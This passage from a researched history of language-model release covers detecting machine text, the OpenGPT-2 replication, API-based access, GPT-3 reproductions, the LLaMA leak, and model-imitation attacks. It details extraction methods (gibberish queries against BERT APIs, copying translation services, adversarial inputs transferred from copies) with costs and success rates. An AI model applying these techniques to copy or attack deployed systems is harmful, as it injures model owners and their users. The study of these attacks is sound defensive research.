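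Zellers and colleagues turned Grover into a detector by training it further on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles to tell the two apart. It labelled 92% of test articles correctly, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. They concluded that Grover itself was the best defence against Grover, and that "release of generators is critical" because a defender without the generator would have little recourse. They released the models to researchers.

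Their explanation concerns how such models choose words. If a model samples from all its probabilities, it occasionally picks an odd word, and the text drifts further from human writing as it goes on. To prevent this, Grover samples only from the most likely tokens, for instance those whose probabilities add up to 96%. This restriction makes the text detectable in a different way. If the model's probabilities are right, a human writer picks a token outside this set 4% of the time, so a human text of 100 tokens has only a 1.7% chance (0.96<sup>100</sup>) of staying inside it throughout, while machine text always does. Zellers and colleagues suggested that a detector similar to the generator works best because it can best estimate which words the generator would have excluded.

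Their own results weaken the headline comparison, because the Grover that scored 92% was about four times as large as any rival. The accuracies below are for articles by the largest Grover. BERT is a Google model that reads text in both directions and is commonly used for classification, and its two versions are slightly smaller than the sizes given:

| Size of detector | Grover | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
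| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.6% | – | – |
| 355 million | 79.5% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| 124 million | 71.3% | 67.7% | 67.2% |

Among the smallest detectors, Grover led GPT-2 by less than four percentage points, and some of that lead may have come from Grover's training on news. Zellers and colleagues also found that a Grover detector trained only on Grover's articles recognised news written by the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, so a defender could detect GPT-2's news without having GPT-2.

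OpenAI's later work counts more directly against the argument. Solaiman and colleagues built a detector from RoBERTa, a Facebook model that does not generate text and has a different architecture from GPT-2. It identified text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy and consistently beat their detectors based on GPT-2 models of equal capacity. They described this as "in part contrary" to the Grover findings. The OpenAI and Grover teams used different kinds of text and different training sets, so their percentages are not comparable. But OpenAI's comparison at equal capacity shows that a generator is not always its own best detector.

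RoBERTa did need to be trained on samples of GPT-2's writing, and samples from the larger versions improved its detection more than samples from the smaller ones. A developer can publish samples without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did in May 2019. Smaller models help too. When Zellers and colleagues trained a detector with only a few articles by the largest Grover, its accuracy was little better than chance. Adding articles by the 355-million-parameter version raised it to around 78%. A staged release therefore lets defenders start developing detectors before the full model is public.

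Having the weights is most useful against an opponent who fine-tunes the generator. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist writing made its output much harder for Grover to detect. Grover still almost never mislabelled human writing, so if it flagged even one or two per cent of a network's posts, an investigator had reason for suspicion. A defender with the weights can fine-tune the model first and train a detector on its output. OpenAI gave the University of Texas access for this kind of research without making the model public. However, a few partners can try far fewer variations than the public could if anyone were able to download the model.

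OpenAI measured the 95% accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts, and a detector that accurate is less useful where machine text is rare. Suppose that a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 of the machine's posts and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human. Platforms would need other evidence, such as how fast an account posts, which they can collect without access to the generator.

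### Reproduction in the records of model theft

Security databases have since recorded OpenGPT-2 as an attack. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, lists it as a case study in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *GPT-2 Model Replication*, a copy of that record, labels the case an exercise and describes five steps, in which the researchers gathered OpenAI's documentation, obtained Grover's code, recreated the dataset and trained a model. No step involves querying GPT-2, and the record links to no known software vulnerability. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) files the case under "model theft" in its own *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023).

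The label makes some sense if we consider only what an attacker would end up with. AVID warns that a skilled, well-equipped bad actor could have replicated GPT-2 and used it before the security community was prepared. Someone planning for that danger may not care whether the actor stole a file or trained a model.

The Brown students worked from a paper OpenAI had published, web pages anyone could read and code another laboratory had shared, so "theft" is the wrong word for what they did. They never had access to the withheld weights, and the weights they produced were different. ATLAS treats the result as a "proxy model", a stand-in on which an attacker can prepare attacks against the original. A good proxy needs fidelity to the original, and similar perplexity does not establish that.

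Guarding servers and limiting queries can stop someone from stealing a model or copying it through its API, but they have no effect on someone who rebuilds it without accessing the system. PromptRiskDB's listed remedy is to release less technical information about a model and its training data. That would have slowed the Brown students, but it would also have made OpenAI's results harder for honest researchers to check. The restriction would also have had to cover Grover, whose code OpenAI did not control.

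### The cost since 2019

Training a GPT-2 has become far cheaper since then, but most of this work concerns the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, which reports often confuse with the full one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later left, wrote a compact training program called llm.c. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports the program's speed and cost as of May 2024 on a rented server with eight processors. OpenAI had released the weights of that version on the day it announced GPT-2, so reproducing it did not give anyone access to a withheld model.

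The program shows how much of the missing know-how is now public. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) uses llm.c as its reference because its recipe is written down in full, including choices researchers usually leave implicit. llm.c also comes with sample weights and intermediate results, so a newcomer can check a new program before training anything. Leahy had nothing like this and discovered his errors only after he had finished his model.

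Programmers also race to train small models. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) describes the goal as reaching a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on one server with eight NVIDIA H100 processors. Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, so the target is a perplexity of about 26.6. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, AI agents had been credited with four recent records by April 2026. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* attributes nearly all the time saved in this race since 2024 to methods that need less computation.

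For the full-size model, the starting point is OpenAI's own training run. Karpathy, in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, puts it at $43,000, from 32 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. He took the figures from a Reddit thread and a model's documentation, and they cover one successful run, without salaries or failed attempts. The later runs each used a single server with eight H100s:

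| Date | What the run produced | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The original GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 168 | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | A reproduction with 1.558 billion parameters | 24 | $672 |
| January 2026 | A different model with a slightly higher test score | 3.04 | $73 |
| February 2026 | An improved version of that model | 2.76 | about $66 |

The 2024 run comes closest to a like-for-like reproduction. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* credits most of the saving to newer processors. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) notes that Karpathy had not evaluated the result comprehensively.

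The 2026 runs come from nanochat, Karpathy's later project, and are meant only to match GPT-2's ability. They train a network of a different design on better-filtered text until its average score on 22 tests beats GPT-2's 0.2565. The February time is from nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*, and its cost is that time multiplied by the $24 an hour Karpathy used in January. The lowest figures, 1.65 hours and less than $50, come from *train your own chatgpt*, a blog post by the software company Apidog.

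Karpathy calculates that the cost of training GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate it would only have halved during the nine months of OpenAI's staged release, so falling prices explain little of why the Brown students succeeded so soon. They could train a $50,000 model in 2019 because Google donated the processors and the Grover team had published its code.

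## 2020 to 2023: API access replaces release, and GPT-3 is reproduced

OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, but with GPT-3 it sold access instead. It described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, and on 11 June it opened an API to approved customers. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could attempt a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, without further training, so one model could support many products.

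OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of the weights. The income would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that few organizations other than large companies could have used the weights, whereas small businesses could afford an API. OpenAI could also restrict access if an application proved harmful, which it could not do after people had downloaded the weights. In 2019 OpenAI had cited only the risk of misuse as its reason for withholding GPT-2. The policy it called safer now also earned money, so it is no longer possible to tell from the decision which reason mattered more. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

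### What an API lets a developer do

OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before they could go live. Reviewers asked how risky and how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. They were most wary of tools that would let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. OpenAI said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It could also change its rules, correct the model or withdraw a function for every user at once.

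*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) illustrates this control with a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics. The customer's program inserts each question into a template of sample exchanges, including one in which a user asks about a presidential candidate and the bot replies that it discusses only mathematics. GPT-3 tends to continue the pattern, so it should refuse similar questions. The chatbot's users cannot edit the template, and OpenAI can read what the program sends and notice if the customer drops the restriction. Someone with the weights could delete the template.

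Shevlane called this kind of arrangement structured access. It combines controls on use (who may use the model, and for what) with controls that stop users from modifying or reproducing it. A developer needs both, because a user who can retrain a model can undo any restriction built into it.

Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a weight file is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Releasing only part of the information works badly, because no part enables only the good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could generate no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot. Shevlane put GPT-2's staged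 release in the same category, because the smaller versions were worse at most things, not just at propaganda.

Shevlane also considered protecting models that run on the user's own machine. A developer can train a model to work only with a secret key, or add weights that ruin its performance if anyone alters them. He thought such methods would be hard to make work compared with keeping the model on the developer's servers.

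### Who may study the model

The main objection to structured access is that a developer with a commercial interest decides who may use and study the model. OpenAI's academic programme in 2020 admitted very few of its tens of thousands of applicants, giving priority to research on fairness and representation. Its first partners included the Middlebury Institute, which had already worked with OpenAI on GPT-2. Researchers who had different questions, or whom OpenAI did not know, had little chance of getting in.

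Shevlane had three replies. First, governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access and require developers to admit outside researchers. Second, publishing the weights is democratic only in a weak sense, because it lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. Third, free availability often helps those who already have power, such as an employer who uses AI to monitor staff who can't monitor the employer in return. The second and third replies are reasonable about use, but only the first helps a scientist who wants to check a company's claims, and it depended on institutions that did not yet exist.

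*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Developers who make that choice themselves may be accused of favouritism or of manipulating public perception, and auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The board would bring in people from a range of disciplines and sectors. Auditors would also need more access than customers get, including to some of the training data and to the model's gradients, which show how small changes would affect its output.

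The fear had some basis, since OpenAI's GPT-2 partners had needed its written approval to publish. But a board could choose among researchers only if developers agreed to submit their models to it or a law required them to. Three years later, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) still treated fair access for researchers as an open question and recommended standard procedures for granting it. It suggested the NAIRR, an American programme to give researchers computing resources, might set these procedures.

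### The attempts to match GPT-3

Several groups set out to build an equivalent of GPT-3, or something close to it:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Resources for training | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 1,287 MWh of electricity | Not released |
| GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Processors lent by Google | Anyone |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | June 2021 | 6 billion | Processors lent by Google | Anyone |
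| GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | February 2022 | 20 billion | About 30% of GPT-3's computation | Anyone |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | 324 MWh | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 176 billion | 433 MWh | Anyone |

EleutherAI was a volunteer collective co-founded by Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2. Google's free processors were not enough for a model of GPT-3's size. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Ben Cottier's study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports that the start-up CoreWeave then lent EleutherAI the hardware for GPT-NeoX free of charge, to test its equipment and learn what training a large model requires. GPT-NeoX was still only a ninth of GPT-3's size, and Cottier counted the project as an unsuccessful attempt at replication.

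Meta came closer to reproducing GPT-3. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) called their largest model comparable to GPT-3 and said that developing it had produced a seventh of GPT-3's carbon emissions. By the figures in *BLOOM* (2022), OPT-175B used about a quarter as much electricity as GPT-3, so the rest of the reduction must have come from cleaner power.

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier compared OPT-175B with GPT-3 on the 14 tests that both had scores for. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate on average, the largest gap he accepted for a replication. Practitioners complained that it was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, and Cottier later conceded that he probably should not have called it a successful replication.

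Zhang and colleagues also published their code and a logbook of the infrastructure problems they met during training. OpenAI had neither released nor explained the software it used to train GPT-3, and research papers usually describe only the successful run. Leahy's first model had shown how much can go wrong when someone tries to reproduce a model from a published description, so the logbook may have been as useful to the next team as the weights.

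BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. The company Hugging Face started the project, and French research agencies contributed €3 million to train the model on a public supercomputer. BLOOM's designers did not try to copy GPT-3 exactly. Even in November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

### Why it took two years

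OpenGPT-2 appeared six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Meta took 23 months to match GPT-3, if it did, and BLOOM became available to the public after about 26 months.

Most of the difference was the cost of computing. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (range $5 million to $33 million), 240 times the $50,000 of donated computing used for OpenGPT-2. He put the total at $49 million, including experiments and failed runs. Newer processors and better public software reduced Meta's cost to $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total.

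Engineering skill was the next obstacle, and money could partly replace it. Cottier thought that with about $2 million for computing, only the three to seven best laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022, because that budget required getting nearly everything right the first time. With $10 million, in Cottier's estimate, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have done it. The raw training data cost far less than the computing.

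OpenAI's paper gave GPT-3's architecture and training settings, which made the model easier to reproduce. Cottier guessed that copying these settings saved EleutherAI about a month. He also guessed that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months, but delayed Meta, which had more engineers, by only two weeks. If he is right, withholding code hinders small groups much more than large companies. Megatron-LM, a program NVIDIA published to split the training of a large model across many processors, later made up for much of the missing code. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all used it.

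OpenAI's strongest competitors were much faster. The British laboratory DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish the result for another year. DeepMind and Google already had the processors, engineers and data. According to Cottier, they had not fully appreciated how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. He guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to 18. Excitement about GPT-3 grew most after API users posted demonstrations on Twitter, so selling access kept the weights private but also showed others why the model was worth reproducing.

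Cottier's estimates also bear on whether publishing weights helps the most dangerous users. Bommasani and colleagues argued that anyone who could run a large disinformation campaign could probably also build a model, so developers should mainly weigh the harm from less capable people, such as spammers and students who cheat. They judged that the benefits of release outweighed that harm. But Cottier calculated that someone with BLOOM's weights could generate text equal to 1% of all tweets for a year for about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in wages. Meta's computing had cost nearly 15 times that total. A group with half a million dollars could therefore afford the campaign but not the model, so the lack of published weights was an obstacle for it until July 2022. It could have paid for GPT-3's API instead, at nearly 17 times the computing cost per word, but OpenAI could have seen what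 it was doing.

Reproduction became cheaper again in March 2022, when DeepMind published better rules for dividing computation between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. The computation for training is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. By DeepMind's rules, a model with only 15 billion parameters could do as well if it trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.05 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a third as many, and the finished model is also far cheaper to run.

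### LLaMA

Meta applied this lesson in LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that it announced in February 2023. The Decoder reported that LLaMA matched and sometimes beat the larger GPT-3 on benchmarks. CyberScoop reported that Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the files on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). The files spread by BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down.

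Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak the first public one of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. A few months earlier, Cottier had left leaks out of his study because they did not seem to have mattered up to then. Shevlane had anticipated the problem in 2022, writing that developers cannot take information back once they have shared it and that recipients can easily pass it on.

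The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If 1,000 people hold a file and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. OpenAI had only four research partners for GPT-2, while Meta wanted many researchers to study LLaMA. An agreement may deter a recipient who fears being identified, but it gives the developer no practical way to recover the file once strangers have it.

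LLaMA's small size made the leak more serious. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model take up 350 gigabytes, too much for any home computer's graphics card. The smallest LLaMA takes up 14 gigabytes, and 4chan users soon claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The early reports recorded that fear but no campaign that used the leaked files.

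Some people still chose to follow Meta's terms after the leak. Researchers at Stanford trained a variant of LLaMA called Alpaca but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* noted the irony that malicious users would work with the leaked model while conscientious researchers kept to the rules. Meta said it would continue its open research, as Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported.

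## 2019 to 2023: Training a copy on a model's answers

Stanford researchers made Alpaca, whose weights they held back, by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions using examples generated by a model that OpenAI sold through its API. Others had already tried this technique, called imitation, on text classifiers and commercial translation systems.

### The procedure

Imitation has four steps:

1. Choose a set of queries, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>m</sub>*.
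2. Send each query to the original model and record its answer, *y<sub>i</sub>*.
3. Train a student model on the pairs of queries and answers.
4. Test the student on new inputs, both for correct answers (accuracy) and for answers that match the original's (fidelity).

In the third step, the attacker adjusts the student's weights, *θ*, to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If *s<sub>θ</sub>*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the student gives to answer *y* after query *x*, the aim is to minimise

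$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log s_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Developers use the same formula to fine-tune a model on answers written by people.

*Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) describes a typical attacker, who sees only the model's outputs, may not know its architecture or training data, and has to limit queries to avoid losing the account. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes the attacker's query budget, the total number of calls to the API, from the data budget, the number of different prompts available. An attacker with few prompts can send each one several times and collect varied answers.

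A student that starts from random weights must learn both the language and the task from the recorded answers. Most attackers therefore start from a pretrained base model, which someone else has trained on a large amount of general text and published.

### Copying a classifier with nonsense

Google had published the weights of BERT, its model for reading and classifying text. A company could add a small final layer, fine-tune the result on its own examples and sell access to it. An attacker could start from the same public weights and would then need to copy only the effect of the fine-tuning.

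Krishna and Papernot (2020) explained in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* that attackers typically had to draw their queries from the same kind of data as the original's training set. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, including Papernot, had found a way around this in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019). They trained several BERT models to act as originals and copied them with meaningless queries. One query was "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", which the original classified as negative in tone with 77% confidence.

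The team made one set of queries from random words and another from Wikipedia text. Tasks with two-part inputs needed more structure. For questions about a passage, they picked random words from the passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. Even the Wikipedia passages therefore came with nonsense questions. The table gives scores on real test questions:

| Task | Queries | Cost of queries | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
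|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

The third row gives F1 scores, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, with a maximum of 100. The costs are based on Google's prices, and all but the first are estimates because Google sold no equivalent service for the other tasks.

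The attack worked best on the simplest task, judging tone, where a tenth as many queries, costing about $6, still produced a copy that was right 89.6% of the time. The copy that answered yes-or-no questions was poor, since always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1%. With 50 times as many queries, at an estimated cost of $516, it reached 72.7%. Returning only the winning label, without probabilities, hardly helped the owner. It lowered the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of the three tasks where the team tried it.

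### Why nonsense works

Pretraining explains much of this result. Krishna and colleagues also trained a small question-answering network from random weights. It scored 70.3 when trained on real questions with BERT's answers, but only 54.0 when trained on nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages. The pretrained student lost far less when trained on the nonsense questions, scoring 86.1 against the original model's 90.6. It already had a good representation of English, so it only had to learn from the answers how to apply this to the task.

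The nonsense queries also carried some information about the task. When the team left out the opening question word and the question mark, the score of the copy trained on random words fell from 79.1 to 71.0. The team then trained five versions of the original model that differed only in their random starting conditions. Queries on which the five agreed produced better copies than queries on which they differed. Even the queries that produced agreement made little sense to people. Three volunteers matched the models' unanimous answers only 22 or 23% of the time, compared with 77% for the correct answers to real questions. The volunteers looked for words that the question and passage shared, and the models may have partly done the same.

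The copies matched the original less closely on strange inputs. The copy trained on Wikipedia text agreed with the original at an F1 of 86.6 on real questions, but at only 59.2 on new nonsense questions of the kind it had trained on. Much of this disagreement probably came from chance differences in training, since the five originals agreed with one another at only 53.0 on such questions.

The attacker didn't need to know which model the owner had started from. A copy of the BERT question-answerer built from XLNet, a stronger public model with a different design, scored 89.2, higher than a copy built from BERT.

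### Commercial translation systems

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied commercial translation systems. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public research collection to Google, Bing and Systran, recorded the German translations and trained a new network on each company's output. They did not see the systems' output probabilities, and their networks started from random weights. Translation is a narrow enough task that millions of examples can replace a pretrained base model.

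To score the copies, they used BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches one by a person:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot b \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *p<sub>n</sub>* is the share of *n*-word sequences in the machine's translation that also occur in the person's, and *b* is a penalty for translations that are too short. Suppose the person wrote "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine wrote "the cat sat on a mat". Five of the machine's six words match, as do three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 1/12, and its fourth root is about 0.54, so the score is 54. One harmless difference in wording lowers the score by 46 points, which is why good systems can score around 30. Researchers normally count matches over a whole test set rather than one sentence.

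The copies scored almost as well as the originals:

| Service | Original, news | Copy, news | Original, talks | Copy, talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

For Nepali to English, where researchers have much less translated text to learn from, Google's system scored 22.1, its copy 22.0 and the best publicly described system 15.1. Training on Google's answers therefore produced a better translator than anyone was known to have built from public data.

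Wallace and colleagues also measured fidelity by scoring each copy's German translations against the original's instead of a person's. The scores ranged from 65.6 to 69.0. In a separate German-to-English experiment, two networks that differed only in their random starting conditions scored 62.1 against each other. The tests were different, but the copies appear to have been about as close to the originals as retrained versions of the same system would be.

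At official prices, the queries would have cost $12,803 from Google or $6,000 from Bing. The team calculated that someone could instead send the sentences through a company's free web page from rented computers for about $10. At five seconds a sentence, this would take 6,207 machine hours, which they could divide among many machines. These figures exclude the cost of training the copy.

### Finding errors with a copy

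The copies also helped the team find inputs that the originals mistranslated. Someone who has a model's weights can calculate how replacing each word of a sentence would affect the output. The team used these calculations to make small changes to sentences until a copy made a chosen mistake, then gave the altered sentences to the commercial service. In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a plea for help made Google's system translate the temperature as 22°C instead of about 39°C.

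In the main test, they tried to turn one word of the translation into its opposite. They succeeded on the copies for more than three-quarters of the sentences. The changes that succeeded there also worked on Google's system 22% of the time, on Systran's 23% and on Bing's 12%. Even the lowest rate is useful to an attacker, who can try many sentences and needs only one that works. In another test, the team found a meaningless phrase that made Bing drop the phrase and everything after it from 76 of 100 translations.

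An attacker can also develop such inputs on any similar model. But attacks developed on a network trained on ordinary human translations worked on Google about half as often as those developed on the copy. Imitation therefore made the service easier to attack as well as providing a free substitute for it. The team reported the faults to all three companies and deleted its copies.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

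A chat model has no single task, so a copier has to choose queries that cover everything people might ask. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write both the queries and the answers. They started with 175 queries and answers written by people, showed the model examples from this set and asked for more. This produced 52,000 different queries with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

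The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test set consisted mainly of everyday requests, such as writing an email, and the authors acknowledged that it might be too small and too uniform. They also found that Alpaca invented facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974.

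OpenAI's terms prohibited using the model's output to develop competing models, which was one reason the Stanford group limited Alpaca to academic research. The group still published the data and the method.

LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, built *Vicuna* (2023) without using the API. They collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT, and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for about $300. OpenAI could not have stopped this by limiting queries or closing accounts, because its users had already published the answers.

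LMSYS had GPT-4 score Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, each out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693. The announcement claimed "90%* ChatGPT quality", with a note that the evaluation was "non-scientific". The percentage is easy to misread because LLaMA without any fine-tuning, which often failed to follow instructions at all, scored 513 in a separate comparison, about 74% of ChatGPT's total. LMSYS also found that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and programming, and that Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning.

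### Style without knowledge

Results like these persuaded many people that withheld models would soon have no advantage over open ones. Wallace and Song, who had shown how cheaply someone could copy a translation system, tested this claim with colleagues at Berkeley in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The group trained copies of ChatGPT from the full GPT-2 and the LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For general imitation, they gathered about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

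At first the copies seemed excellent. About 70 paid raters compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good or better. The prompts excluded programming, which most raters could not have checked.

The copies did much worse on tests with known answers. General imitation did not improve on the base model in factual questions, programming or a broad multiple-choice exam, and sometimes lowered its scores. Adding more conversations did not help. What the copies had learned was ChatGPT's manner of answering:

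| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before training | Copy, 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The last column shows how similar two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt are, which is roughly as close as a copy could get to ChatGPT's answers. In one example, ChatGPT and the copy both explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an introduction, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong.

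A rater without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors. GPT-4's judgements were similar to the human raters', so it may have missed the errors too. This undermines Vicuna's evaluation in particular, because LMSYS used GPT-4 to judge Vicuna, which had the same base model and much the same training data.

Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. By LMSYS's figures, LLaMA was trained on a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as the largest imitation set contained. Training on a better model's answers could also do harm, because a model trained to state facts it has not learned may start to guess.

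### Narrower tasks and stronger base models

Gudibande and colleagues also tried imitating ChatGPT on a single task. They gave it ten sample questions from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and had it write 6,000 similar questions with short answers. The table shows how the copies then scored on the test, on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Base model | Before imitation | After general conversations | After 6,000 similar questions |
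|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Narrow imitation closed nearly two-thirds of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT, using a small fraction of the data. Some of the gain may come from format. The test requires an exact match, which favours a model trained to answer in a few words over one trained to chat. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that this kind of mismatch between training and test explained some of the falls in score. Format is less likely to explain why general imitation did not help on the multiple-choice exam, because the models saw five sample questions with answers before each test question.

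A larger base model improved the scores more than additional conversations did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation poses little threat to a company whose base model is far ahead of the public ones, but a greater threat to one that fine-tunes a public model on private data. The earlier BERT experiments fit this conclusion, since the originals and the copies started from the same public weights. A company's protection therefore shrinks whenever someone publishes a stronger base model, even if its withheld model and API stay the same.

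These limits are more reassuring about commercial rivals than about misuse. A rival that wants to replace ChatGPT has to match all of its abilities, while a criminal may want only one of them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes such narrow copying as a particular threat to API providers, because copiers can use all their queries on one valuable skill.

Gudibande and colleagues noted that they had collected data in simple ways and that better methods might work. The developers of Lion, another imitation of ChatGPT, tried one. They trained Lion in rounds and had ChatGPT write new instructions for it between rounds, making about 450,000 requests in all. According to *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), Lion improved on earlier copies but still trailed ChatGPT on complex reasoning.

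Researchers still accept the 2023 finding, but they no longer apply it to every kind of output. *Imprinting* (2026) cites it as evidence that copying a teacher's outputs need not recover the teacher's abilities, but also cites work in which a teacher's written explanations did transfer ability. Reasoning traces reopened the question on a larger scale after the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train much smaller models. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these models acquired advanced reasoning ability.

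## 2024: Computing part of a commercial model from its API

Parameter recovery yields some of the original model's weights, unlike imitation. Until 2024 researchers had managed it only with networks far smaller than a commercial language model. In March 2024 two groups independently showed that OpenAI's customers could compute the width of its models through the API. One of the groups also recovered the entire last layer of two older models, for $4 and $12.

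### Exact extraction of small networks

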